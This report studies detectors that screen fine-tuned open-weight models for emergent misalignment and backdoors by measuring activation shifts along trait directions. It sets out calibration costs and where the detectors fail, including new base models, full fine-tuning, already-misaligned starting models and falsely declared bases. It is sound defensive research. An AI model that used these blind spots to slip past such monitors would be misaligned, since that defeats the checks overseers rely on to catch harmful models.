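A detector calibrated on some models may still rank another model's derivatives in roughly the right order, but its threshold often fails. This matters for detectors that compute the same named directions afresh in each model, instead of translating vectors, and reuse only the rule that turns scores into a verdict. Nghiem and colleagues' detector for emergent misalignment, which works this way, missed 1.8% of dangerous cases in the four models used to calibrate it, but one version of it missed every dangerous case in Qwen2.5-14B.

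### Seven directions in each model

The directions come from contrasting system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation begins. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and an opposing one tells it to disregard safety and ethics. They combined every prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model answers. This gave 150 activations on each side. The direction is the difference between the means of the two sides, scaled to length 1.

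The other six traits are honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence. All seven directions come from the model before harmful fine-tuning, so this step doesn't require a misaligned derivative. It also doesn't require an activation map or token matching. The researchers tested each model's layers and chose the one where the directions changed its answers most while leaving them coherent.

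The method relies on the same prompts bringing out the same trait in every model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recommends a similar approach, using a contrast between chosen conditions to find a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. In the three models it studied, the main axis of variation between personas was close to this direction, but another model's main axis might represent something else. The contrast at least specifies what the direction is supposed to represent.

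### From seven scores to a verdict

Each derivative has seven scores, one for each of these directions. A score is how far the derivative's activations shift from the base model's along that direction, divided by the length of the base model's average activation so that models of different scale can be compared.

The last step is a regression that predicts from these seven numbers how often the derivative gives misaligned answers. To calibrate it, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with LoRA on four datasets:

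- insecure code
- bad medical advice
- mostly harmless conversations, with some answers that comply with harmful requests
- school mathematics, as a harmless control

The researchers saved 13 copies of the model, called checkpoints, during each training run. Each checkpoint answered 72 questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned. If all 72 are gradable, four misaligned answers make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so a single answer can decide the label.

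They tried three kinds of regression. Ridge regression predicts the misalignment rate from a weighted sum of the seven numbers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, which sort cases by a series of cut-offs. Gradient boosting also uses trees, but each one corrects the errors of those before it. With all three, the detector flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate is above 6%.

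### Results on the calibration models

Nghiem and colleagues tested the detector on the same four models after training them on new datasets. Two of these, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, produced misalignment. The third, number sequences with negative associations, did not. The random forest missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Here is how it compares with some of the alternatives:

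| What the detector reads | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil" persona vector | ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main axes of activation change | ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
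| Size of the activation change | random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits matters. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions. The single "evil" vector found nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones, so a screen built on one misalignment direction may raise too many false alarms.

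The 2.0% false positive rate may be somewhat optimistic. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest to gradient boosting, which flagged almost six times as many safe checkpoints. The safe checkpoints were also a narrow sample, because 156 came from the number sequences and the other 95 from harmful training runs that had not yet crossed the 6% line.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found internal drift less informative. In its experiments, drift rose and fell throughout training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

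### Harmless training can cause large shifts too

The seven scores have the same names in every model, so one can compare drift across families without an activation map. Nghiem and colleagues found that one dominant pattern, a loss of harmlessness and helpfulness with a rise in power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation between training runs. Each model's own main pattern had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.96 with the shared one. In Llama and Gemma, however, training on school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far, so the shared pattern may not be specific to misalignment.

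To separate the effects of harmful content from those of fine-tuning in general, the researchers used a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of the four models on each version. Models trained on the dangerous stories gave misaligned answers 7.4–26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on the safe ones.

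The safe stories still caused large shifts. In Llama they were 72% as large as those from the dangerous stories, and in Qwen 65%. But the detector predicted a misalignment rate of only 3.4% for the harmless Llama models, compared with 16.3% for the dangerous ones. Across all checkpoints in this experiment, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. Four of its six misses were in Qwen, where only eight checkpoints were dangerous, most of them only slightly.

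Normalisation alone would not have been enough in this experiment. After division by activation length, the harmless Llama models had shifted by about 0.41 and the dangerous Mistral models by only 0.23, so any threshold that flagged the Mistral models would also have flagged the Llama models. The detector did well partly because it used a separate regression for each model.

### Unfamiliar base models

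For a new base model, the question is whether a regression fitted on other models still works. Nghiem and colleagues fitted one on all four calibration models together and applied it to Qwen2.5-14B and to Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They computed the trait directions in each new model but used none of its fine-tuned derivatives for calibration. They then compared this with a regression fitted on the new model's own derivatives:

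| Model tested | Regression fitted on | Regression | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | the four smaller models | random forest | 100% | 0.0% | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | the four smaller models | gradient boosting | 94.5% | 3.2% | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | the four smaller models | ridge | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | random forest | 16.4% | 0.0% | 0.930 |
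| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | ridge | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.954 |
| Phi-4 | the four smaller models | random forest | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.992 |
| Phi-4 | the four smaller models | ridge | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.989 |
| Phi-4 | Phi-4 | random forest | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.996 |

Calibrating on a model from the same family did not help. The detector worked much better on Phi-4, which has no relative among the calibration models, than on Qwen2.5-14B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was one of them. The random forest was the best regression for the calibration models but the worst for Qwen2.5-14B. It learns cut-offs at particular score values, so it may predict a low rate for every derivative of a model whose scores shift less than the others'. Ridge regression responds to any change in the scores, which may be why it worked better.

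A random forest also cannot predict a rate higher than the highest one in its calibration data. When the researchers removed all the harmful advice and the sports stories from that data, no remaining Qwen or Gemma checkpoint had a rate above 6%, so the detector could not flag anything in those two models and missed every dangerous checkpoint. Calibrating a random forest therefore requires some dangerous derivatives.

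The most informative traits also vary between families. Honesty was the most useful of the seven traits in Mistral but the second least useful in Llama and Qwen. No trait appeared in the best set of three for all of these models. A small shared set can still work, since honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together did as well as all seven on the main test. But the set that looked safest on the calibration data, harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness, missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint.

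Detectors that use weights instead of activations have the same difficulty. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for adapters with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase sets off. They fitted separate detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and each separated harmful adapters from clean ones perfectly, but the most informative of their five statistics was different for each model.

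### Other training methods and starting points

Even on a familiar base model, a detector can miss dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a detector on LoRA adapters and tested it on full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The random forest missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged no safe ones, while gradient boosting missed 21.5% and flagged 2.6% of safe ones. The AUROC was still 0.92–0.93. Drift builds up over about 60 training steps with LoRA but levels off within 10 with full fine-tuning, and the predicted rates were too low.

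The detector failed completely on models that were already misaligned before the monitored training began. It measures change from the starting model, so misalignment present at the start cancels out. Recalibrating it did not solve the problem. With the threshold for a dangerous checkpoint set at 15% misaligned answers or lower, the recalibrated detector flagged every safe checkpoint. At 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones, but that threshold counts a model that gives misaligned answers a fifth of the time as safe. A screener could face this problem when someone fine-tunes an already harmful derivative of a released model and names that derivative as the base. Measuring change from the developer's original release should help, if the screener can identify that release.

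### One threshold for four families

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used one set of thresholds for 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The tool computes a direction in each model from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups. This measure has no units, so there is no need to divide it by activation length. A model's safety training looks intact if the separation is above 3.5 and absent if it is below 2.0.

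Messenger recalculated the thresholds with each of the 14 models left out in turn, and the new thresholds classified 10 of the left-out models correctly. Two of the four errors are debatable. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an official release, failed the test, but it complied with 95% of harmful requests. The tool also gave an altered Llama model a more severe rating than its label, but that model complied with 93%.

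The other two were clear misses. One was a Gemma model whose uploader had tried to remove its ability to refuse, and the other was an "uncensored" Llama model called DarkIdol. Their separations were 4.54 and 5.45, well inside the normal range, but they complied with 100% and 97% of harmful requests. Comparing the Gemma model's direction with the original Gemma's revealed the change, but the same comparison showed nothing wrong with DarkIdol. Messenger's tool tests whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model can do that while still complying with the harmful ones.

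### Why a good ranking can come with a useless threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but whether a threshold works also depends on their values. Suppose that in the calibration models, the predicted misalignment rates are 1–3% for safe derivatives and 8–15% for dangerous ones. A threshold of 6% separates them. In a new model, the predictions might be 0.5–1% and 2–5%. Every dangerous derivative still scores above every safe one, so the AUROC is 1, but the detector misses all the dangerous ones because they score below 6%.

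More generally, if a new model changes every score from s to a·s + b, where a is positive, the ranking of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The threshold τ would have to become a·τ + b, but a and b can't be determined from the ranking.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports an extreme example. For Qwen2.5-1.5B adapters, a statistic computed from the weights was higher for every backdoored adapter than for every clean adapter of the same rank (8, 16 or 32). But the threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An adapter's settings file gives its rank, so a screener could use a separate threshold for each rank. Moving to Qwen2.5-7B caused a worse problem because the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.65, and changing the threshold can't improve the AUROC.

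The failure on Qwen2.5-14B was a mixture of the two. Lowering the random forest's threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut its misses from 100% to 38.2% without any false positives. For ridge regression, a threshold of 5% would have cut misses from 34.5% to 18.2%, with 3.2% false positives. Nghiem and colleagues could find these thresholds only because they already knew which checkpoints were dangerous.

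Even rewording the system prompts can make a threshold less reliable. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 prompts, the AUROC on the main test fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. A screener should therefore treat the prompts as part of the calibrated detector.

Safe prompts alone are enough to control false positives, if they resemble the prompts being tested. Alpman and Altun first set a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe prompts, using text unlike the test prompts. With that threshold, translated probes flagged 31% of safe test prompts and native probes flagged 27%, so translation was not the main cause of the false positives. When they set the threshold on safe prompts of the same kind as the test's, the rate fell to about 5%, and the translated probes still caught 81% of unsafe prompts.

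The same idea should work for derivatives. If the threshold is the highest score among n harmless derivatives, another harmless derivative of the same kind has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, so using 49 would give a false positive rate of 2%. Estimating how many dangerous derivatives fall below the threshold requires dangerous examples.

### Screening 1,000 derivatives

Misaligned derivatives are probably rare among uploads, whereas nearly half the checkpoints in the main test were dangerous. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 derivatives are misaligned. With the error rates from the main test, the random forest would find 10 × 0.982 = 9.8 of them on average and flag 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 harmless ones. Only a third of the flagged models would be misaligned. The other results give these averages:

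| Models screened | Detector | Misaligned found, of 10 | Harmless flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration models | random forest | 9.8 | 20 |
| Calibration models | "evil" vector, ridge | 9.6 | 252 |
| Calibration models, full fine-tuning | random forest | 7.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no recalibration | random forest | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no recalibration | ridge | 6.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, recalibrated | random forest | 8.4 | 0 |
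| Phi-4, no recalibration | random forest | 10 | 73 |
| Phi-4, no recalibration | ridge | 10 | 146 |
| Phi-4, recalibrated | random forest | 10 | 58 |

Comparing these detectors by accuracy would be misleading. The random forest that flags nothing in Qwen2.5-14B would classify 990 of the 1,000 derivatives correctly, or 99%, while the one that finds nearly all the misaligned calibration models would classify about 98% correctly.

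The false positive rates of zero for harmless models are also uncertain. The Qwen2.5-14B test had only 62 safe checkpoints. Even if these were independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, or 47 false alarms per 1,000 harmless models. The checkpoints came from a few training runs, so the uncertainty is even greater.

False positive rates also depend on what the harmless derivatives learned and for how long. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four calibration models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, instead of the usual 1,000. None became dangerous, but a simple detector that used only the size of the shift along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps to the calculation, and a long harmless run to the calibration data, reduced the rate to zero in three models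 and 2.8% in Gemma. A screener often won't know how many steps an uploaded model was trained for, so may not be able to apply this correction.

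## What does a new direction for each base model cost, and when is translation cheaper?

A native direction for an 8-billion-parameter base model costs between a cent and ten dollars, so translation can save little. Calibrating a detector costs more, roughly $40 to $95 per base model, mainly because a judge model has to grade thousands of answers. Translation avoids the need for labelled examples and misaligned reference models, but fitting the map still requires running the target model, often on more text than a native direction needs. Most derivatives descend from a few model families, so a modest number of native directions would cover a large share of them.

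### What the estimates assume

The estimates below are for one model with 8 billion parameters. They assume that:

- reading a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six
- an Nvidia H100 GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, and costs $3 an hour
- a prompt or neutral text has 100 tokens, a training example 500 and an answer 300
- the GPU writes 5,000 tokens a second when it answers many questions at once
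- the judge reads 700 tokens per call, at $2.50 per million tokens

The time to read a set of texts is then

seconds = 2 × parameters × tokens / operations per second

Real jobs take longer than the formula predicts. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100s for about 24 hours, or 72 GPU-hours, to collect 100 million pairs of activations from two 8-billion-parameter models, while the formula gives 2.2 GPU-hours. Storage may explain much of the difference, since the pairs take up about 1.6 terabytes at 4,096 numbers per activation. A screen stores far less, but the upper estimates below still multiply every GPU time by 30 to be safe.

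| Item | Work | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based directions, seven traits | 2,100 prompts | 8 seconds to 4 minutes | $0.01 to $0.21 |
| Direction from a misaligned fine-tune | training on 6,000 examples | 6 minutes to 3 hours | $0.30 to $9 |
| Calibration | 12 training runs, 11,232 graded answers | 36 minutes to 18 hours | $41 to $94 |
| Ridge map, target model only | 16,000 texts | 1 to 32 minutes | $0.05 to $1.60 |
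| Crosscoder, per pair of models | 100 million activation pairs | 96 hours, as reported | $288 |

### Native directions

Nghiem and colleagues run 300 prompts for each of their seven traits. At 100 tokens each, the 2,100 prompts take

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 210,000 / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 8.4 seconds

Loading the model onto the GPU probably takes longer than computing a new direction. Using fewer prompts isn't worthwhile either. Cutting the system prompts on each side of a trait from five to three would save about three seconds, but it raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed from 1.8% to an average of 2.8%, and to 7.4% in the worst of 20 random selections.

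Choosing the layer takes more work than computing the directions. For each of seven traits, Nghiem and colleagues steered the model toward and away from the trait on 20 prompts, at four strengths and in four candidate layers. That makes 7 × 20 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 4,480 answers, or about 4.5 minutes of GPU time. A screener could skip this step and pick a layer near the middle. This is safer in Llama and Gemma, where the detector's AUROC varied by only about 0.01 between the candidate layers, than in Mistral and Qwen, where it varied more.

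Getting a direction from a misaligned fine-tune requires a training run. Syed trained each model for one pass over about 6,000 examples of insecure code, which would take about six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Running the 115 prompts through both the fine-tuned model and its original adds about a second.

The larger burden may be on the researcher's time, because a harmful training recipe does not work equally well in every model. Nghiem and colleagues chose a learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, and halved their usual rate for Llama on insecure code because its answers had become incoherent. Even then, the five datasets that did not consist of harmful advice produced 98 dangerous checkpoints in Mistral and only eight in Qwen. Someone who needs a misaligned Qwen model may have to try several datasets. Prompt-based directions avoid this problem, and researchers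 can reuse the prompts in every model.

### Calibration

Nghiem and colleagues did each calibration run with three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs and 624 checkpoints across their four models. GPT-4o judged each of a checkpoint's 72 answers twice, once for alignment and once for coherence.

For a single model, this comes to 12 runs, 156 checkpoints and 22,464 judge calls. The calls cost about $39 on the assumptions above, and the GPU time costs $2 to $55. All four models together would cost $160 to $380.

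A cheaper judge might reduce this cost. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, graded the final checkpoints of 36 test runs, its label for each one, dangerous or safe, matched GPT-4o's. The two judges agreed less often on individual answers, so they could still label checkpoints near the threshold differently.

For an unpopular base model, it may be cheaper to skip the detector and test every derivative directly. Asking one derivative the 72 questions and grading its answers costs about $0.26, nearly all of it for the judge. Calibration costs as much as testing

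$41 / $0.26 ≈ 160 derivatives

This is expected, because calibration itself involves testing 156 checkpoints. With the slower GPU times, the break-even point rises to about 270 derivatives. Until that point, a calibrated detector takes more GPU time than the tests it is meant to replace. After it, the savings grow quickly, because reading 115 prompts takes about half a second per derivative.

A screener who only needs to control false positives can spend less if the base model is popular, because they can download harmless derivatives instead of training them. A false positive rate of about 2% requires 49 derivatives, and testing them all to confirm that they are harmless would cost about $13. The false negative rate would remain unknown.

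### Fitting a map means running the target model

For each ridge map, Sadeghi and Becker ran 16,000 neutral texts, including those used to choose the penalty, through the target model. That is nearly eight times as many as Nghiem and colleagues needed for seven native directions. These Wikipedia sentences are probably shorter than 100 tokens, but even at 25 tokens each, the target model would process almost twice as much text for the map as for the seven directions. The regression itself can run on an ordinary processor.

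Maps can be fitted on less data. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences, fewer than the 2,100 prompts used for seven traits, but twice the 300 used for one. Syed used only 115 prompts, which probably contributed to the map's poor results.

Suppose that a native direction costs d per base model, and that fitting a map to a new model costs m. For N base models, N native directions cost N × d. Translating from one reference model costs d for the first direction and m for each of the others, plus one run of the reference model on the fitting texts, which is small enough to ignore. Translation is cheaper if

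d + (N − 1)m < Nd

Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by N − 1 leaves m < d. Translation therefore takes fewer resources only if fitting a map takes fewer than computing a native direction, however many base models there are.

Translation usually doesn't save money on prompt-based directions. On the lower estimates, a new direction (d) costs about one cent and a map (m) about five. If the direction would otherwise come from a misaligned fine-tune, a map saves about 25 cents per model, or a few dollars on the upper estimates. The saving would be much larger, at least $40 per model, if a translated detector could keep its old threshold. But thresholds often fail on a new base model even with freshly computed directions, and a screener can't tell whether a translated detector works without testing it on known derivatives of the target, which cancels most of that saving.

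Crosscoders take far more compute. In addition to collecting activations, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder for about 24 hours on one H100, for a total of 96 GPU-hours per pair. They also sent about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, mostly to describe features, which translating a known vector does not require. A crosscoder makes more sense for finding unexpected differences, such as the feature for refusing copyright requests in GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers had not known to look for.

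### How costs grow with more base models

Someone who wants to translate between every pair of models, instead of from one reference model, needs many more maps:

| Base models | Native directions | Maps from one reference | Maps between all pairs | Crosscoders for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | N − 1 | N(N − 1) | N(N − 1)/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 2,450 | 1,225 |

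The number of maps grows quadratically with the number of models. Syed's experiment had four models and therefore 12 maps, and ten models would need 90. Fitting 90 ridge maps takes only ten model runs, because each model has to process the neutral texts only once, plus 90 regressions on an ordinary processor. Checking that all 90 maps work is harder.

One crosscoder translates in both directions, which halves the number needed, but each must be trained on a GPU. At 96 GPU-hours per pair, 45 crosscoders would take 4,320 GPU-hours and cost about $13,000. Reusing stored activations would reduce this, but each pair would still need 24 hours of training.

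### A few families account for most derivatives

Hugging Face lists nearly three million models on the Hub, the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to the company's summer 2026 report on open models, quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 of these are derivatives of Qwen. That is 4.7 times the number for Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. Google's models have 82,506 derivatives, which probably include derivatives of older Google models as well as of Gemma.

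Newer uploads are even more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the open-model ecosystem, found that Qwen's monthly share of new derivatives had reached 69% by February 2026, while Llama's had fallen from 25% in November 2023 to 11%. Gemma's was about 10%. The report also gives a more cautious figure for Qwen, 40% or more between May 2025 and March 2026. On these figures, the three families account for 60% to 90% of new derivatives.

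New Qwen derivatives appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026, but these counts are hard to compare over time. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports more than 113,000 models with Qwen as their base by mid-2025. At that daily rate, the first seven months of 2026 would account for the whole increase from 113,000 to 151,448, leaving almost no growth for the second half of 2025. The two counts probably use different definitions.

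Some derivatives hardly need a separate check. Unsloth, the third-largest source after Qwen and Google, publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models. A compressed copy should behave much like its original, though a careful screener would confirm this on a sample.

A family is not a single base model, so the number of directions needed is larger than these shares suggest. A collection of models in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) includes derivatives of five different Qwen models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer:

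| Base model | Derivatives in the collection |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 7 |

This small collection shows that one family's derivatives can be spread over several sizes and versions, though it is not a representative sample of the Hub. Each of these models would need its own direction, except perhaps close variants such as the last one and its post-trained version.

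Even so, the total cost is small. Extracting prompt-based directions for 50 base models of 8 billion parameters would take 7 minutes of GPU time, or 3.5 hours on the slower estimate. Calibrating a detector for each would cost $2,000 to $4,700. Testing all 151,448 Qwen derivatives with the 72 questions would cost about $39,000 if they all had 8 billion parameters, or $55,000 with the slower GPU times. Hugging Face or a government institute could afford that, so the case for a cheap screen is stronger for smaller organisations and for anyone who wants to follow up with longer, more expensive tests.

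Downloading and loading the models may cost more than running the screen. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 gigabytes. At one minute per model, loading every Qwen derivative would take about 2,500 GPU-hours and cost $7,600, whereas processing the 115 prompts would take about 20 hours in total. A translated direction wouldn't reduce the loading cost, because the screener has to load each derivative anyway.

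### Missing and incorrect records

A screen measures a derivative's shift from its base model, so the screener has to know which model that is. Uploaders can name it in a field on the model's page, but not all do. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models altered to remove their refusals, could not identify the base model for 777 of 12,360 repositories, or 6%. The rate may differ for ordinary derivatives.

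Hugging Face's mid-2025 figures suggest a larger gap. More than 200,000 repositories had a Qwen tag, but only about 113,000 were counted as using Qwen as a base. Some of the others may be derivatives with no declared base, while some may just mention Qwen or share its design, so the difference of about 87,000 is only a rough upper limit on the number of missing records.

For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four people checked models by hand, partly to see whether each was derived from another. They sometimes had to consult papers and code repositories because the model's page lacked this information. In the same study, 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations away from the original. The declared base of such a model may itself be a misaligned derivative, so the screener should trace the chain back to the developer's original release.

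It is harder to find out how often a declared base is wrong. The provenance study mentioned above develops a test to identify a derivative's parent models, but it takes its known parent and child models from the field where uploaders declare the base. Its results therefore can't show how often that field is wrong. Uploaders could also name the wrong model on purpose.

A screener that already has native directions for many base models can check which one a derivative came from with little compute. It can store each base model's average activation on the 115 prompts, then compare the derivative's average with the stored averages from models with the same hidden size. The closest match is probably the true base or a near relative. Heavy fine-tuning could make this comparison misleading, so comparing the weights directly would be a useful second check.

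Translation does not solve the problem of an unknown base model. One could fit a map directly from a reference model to the derivative, but the map's constant term accounts for the difference between the two models' average activations. If fine-tuning had shifted every activation by the same amount, the constant term would absorb that shift, and the derivative would look normal.

### When translation is still worth trying

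Translation is most useful when someone has a direction they cannot recreate in the target model. Suppose a screener finds a misaligned Qwen derivative whose training data is secret. They can compute its direction by comparing the model with its base, but they can't repeat the training on Llama. System prompts may not reproduce the behaviour either, especially if no one understands it well enough to describe it. A ridge map needs only neutral text and costs a few cents to a few dollars, so it would be a cheap way to look for similar derivatives of Llama.

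Translation is also useful when the owner of the harmful data will not share it, for example because it contains dangerous instructions. The owner could publish the direction, and others could translate it without seeing the data or training a misaligned model. A direction that took a lot of work to find, such as one from a crosscoder, may also be worth translating before anyone repeats the search in another model.

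In all these cases, the translated direction would be an extra check alongside native directions. A high score would justify testing the derivative directly, which costs about 26 cents. A low score would mean little until someone had shown that the translated direction can detect a misaligned derivative of that base model.
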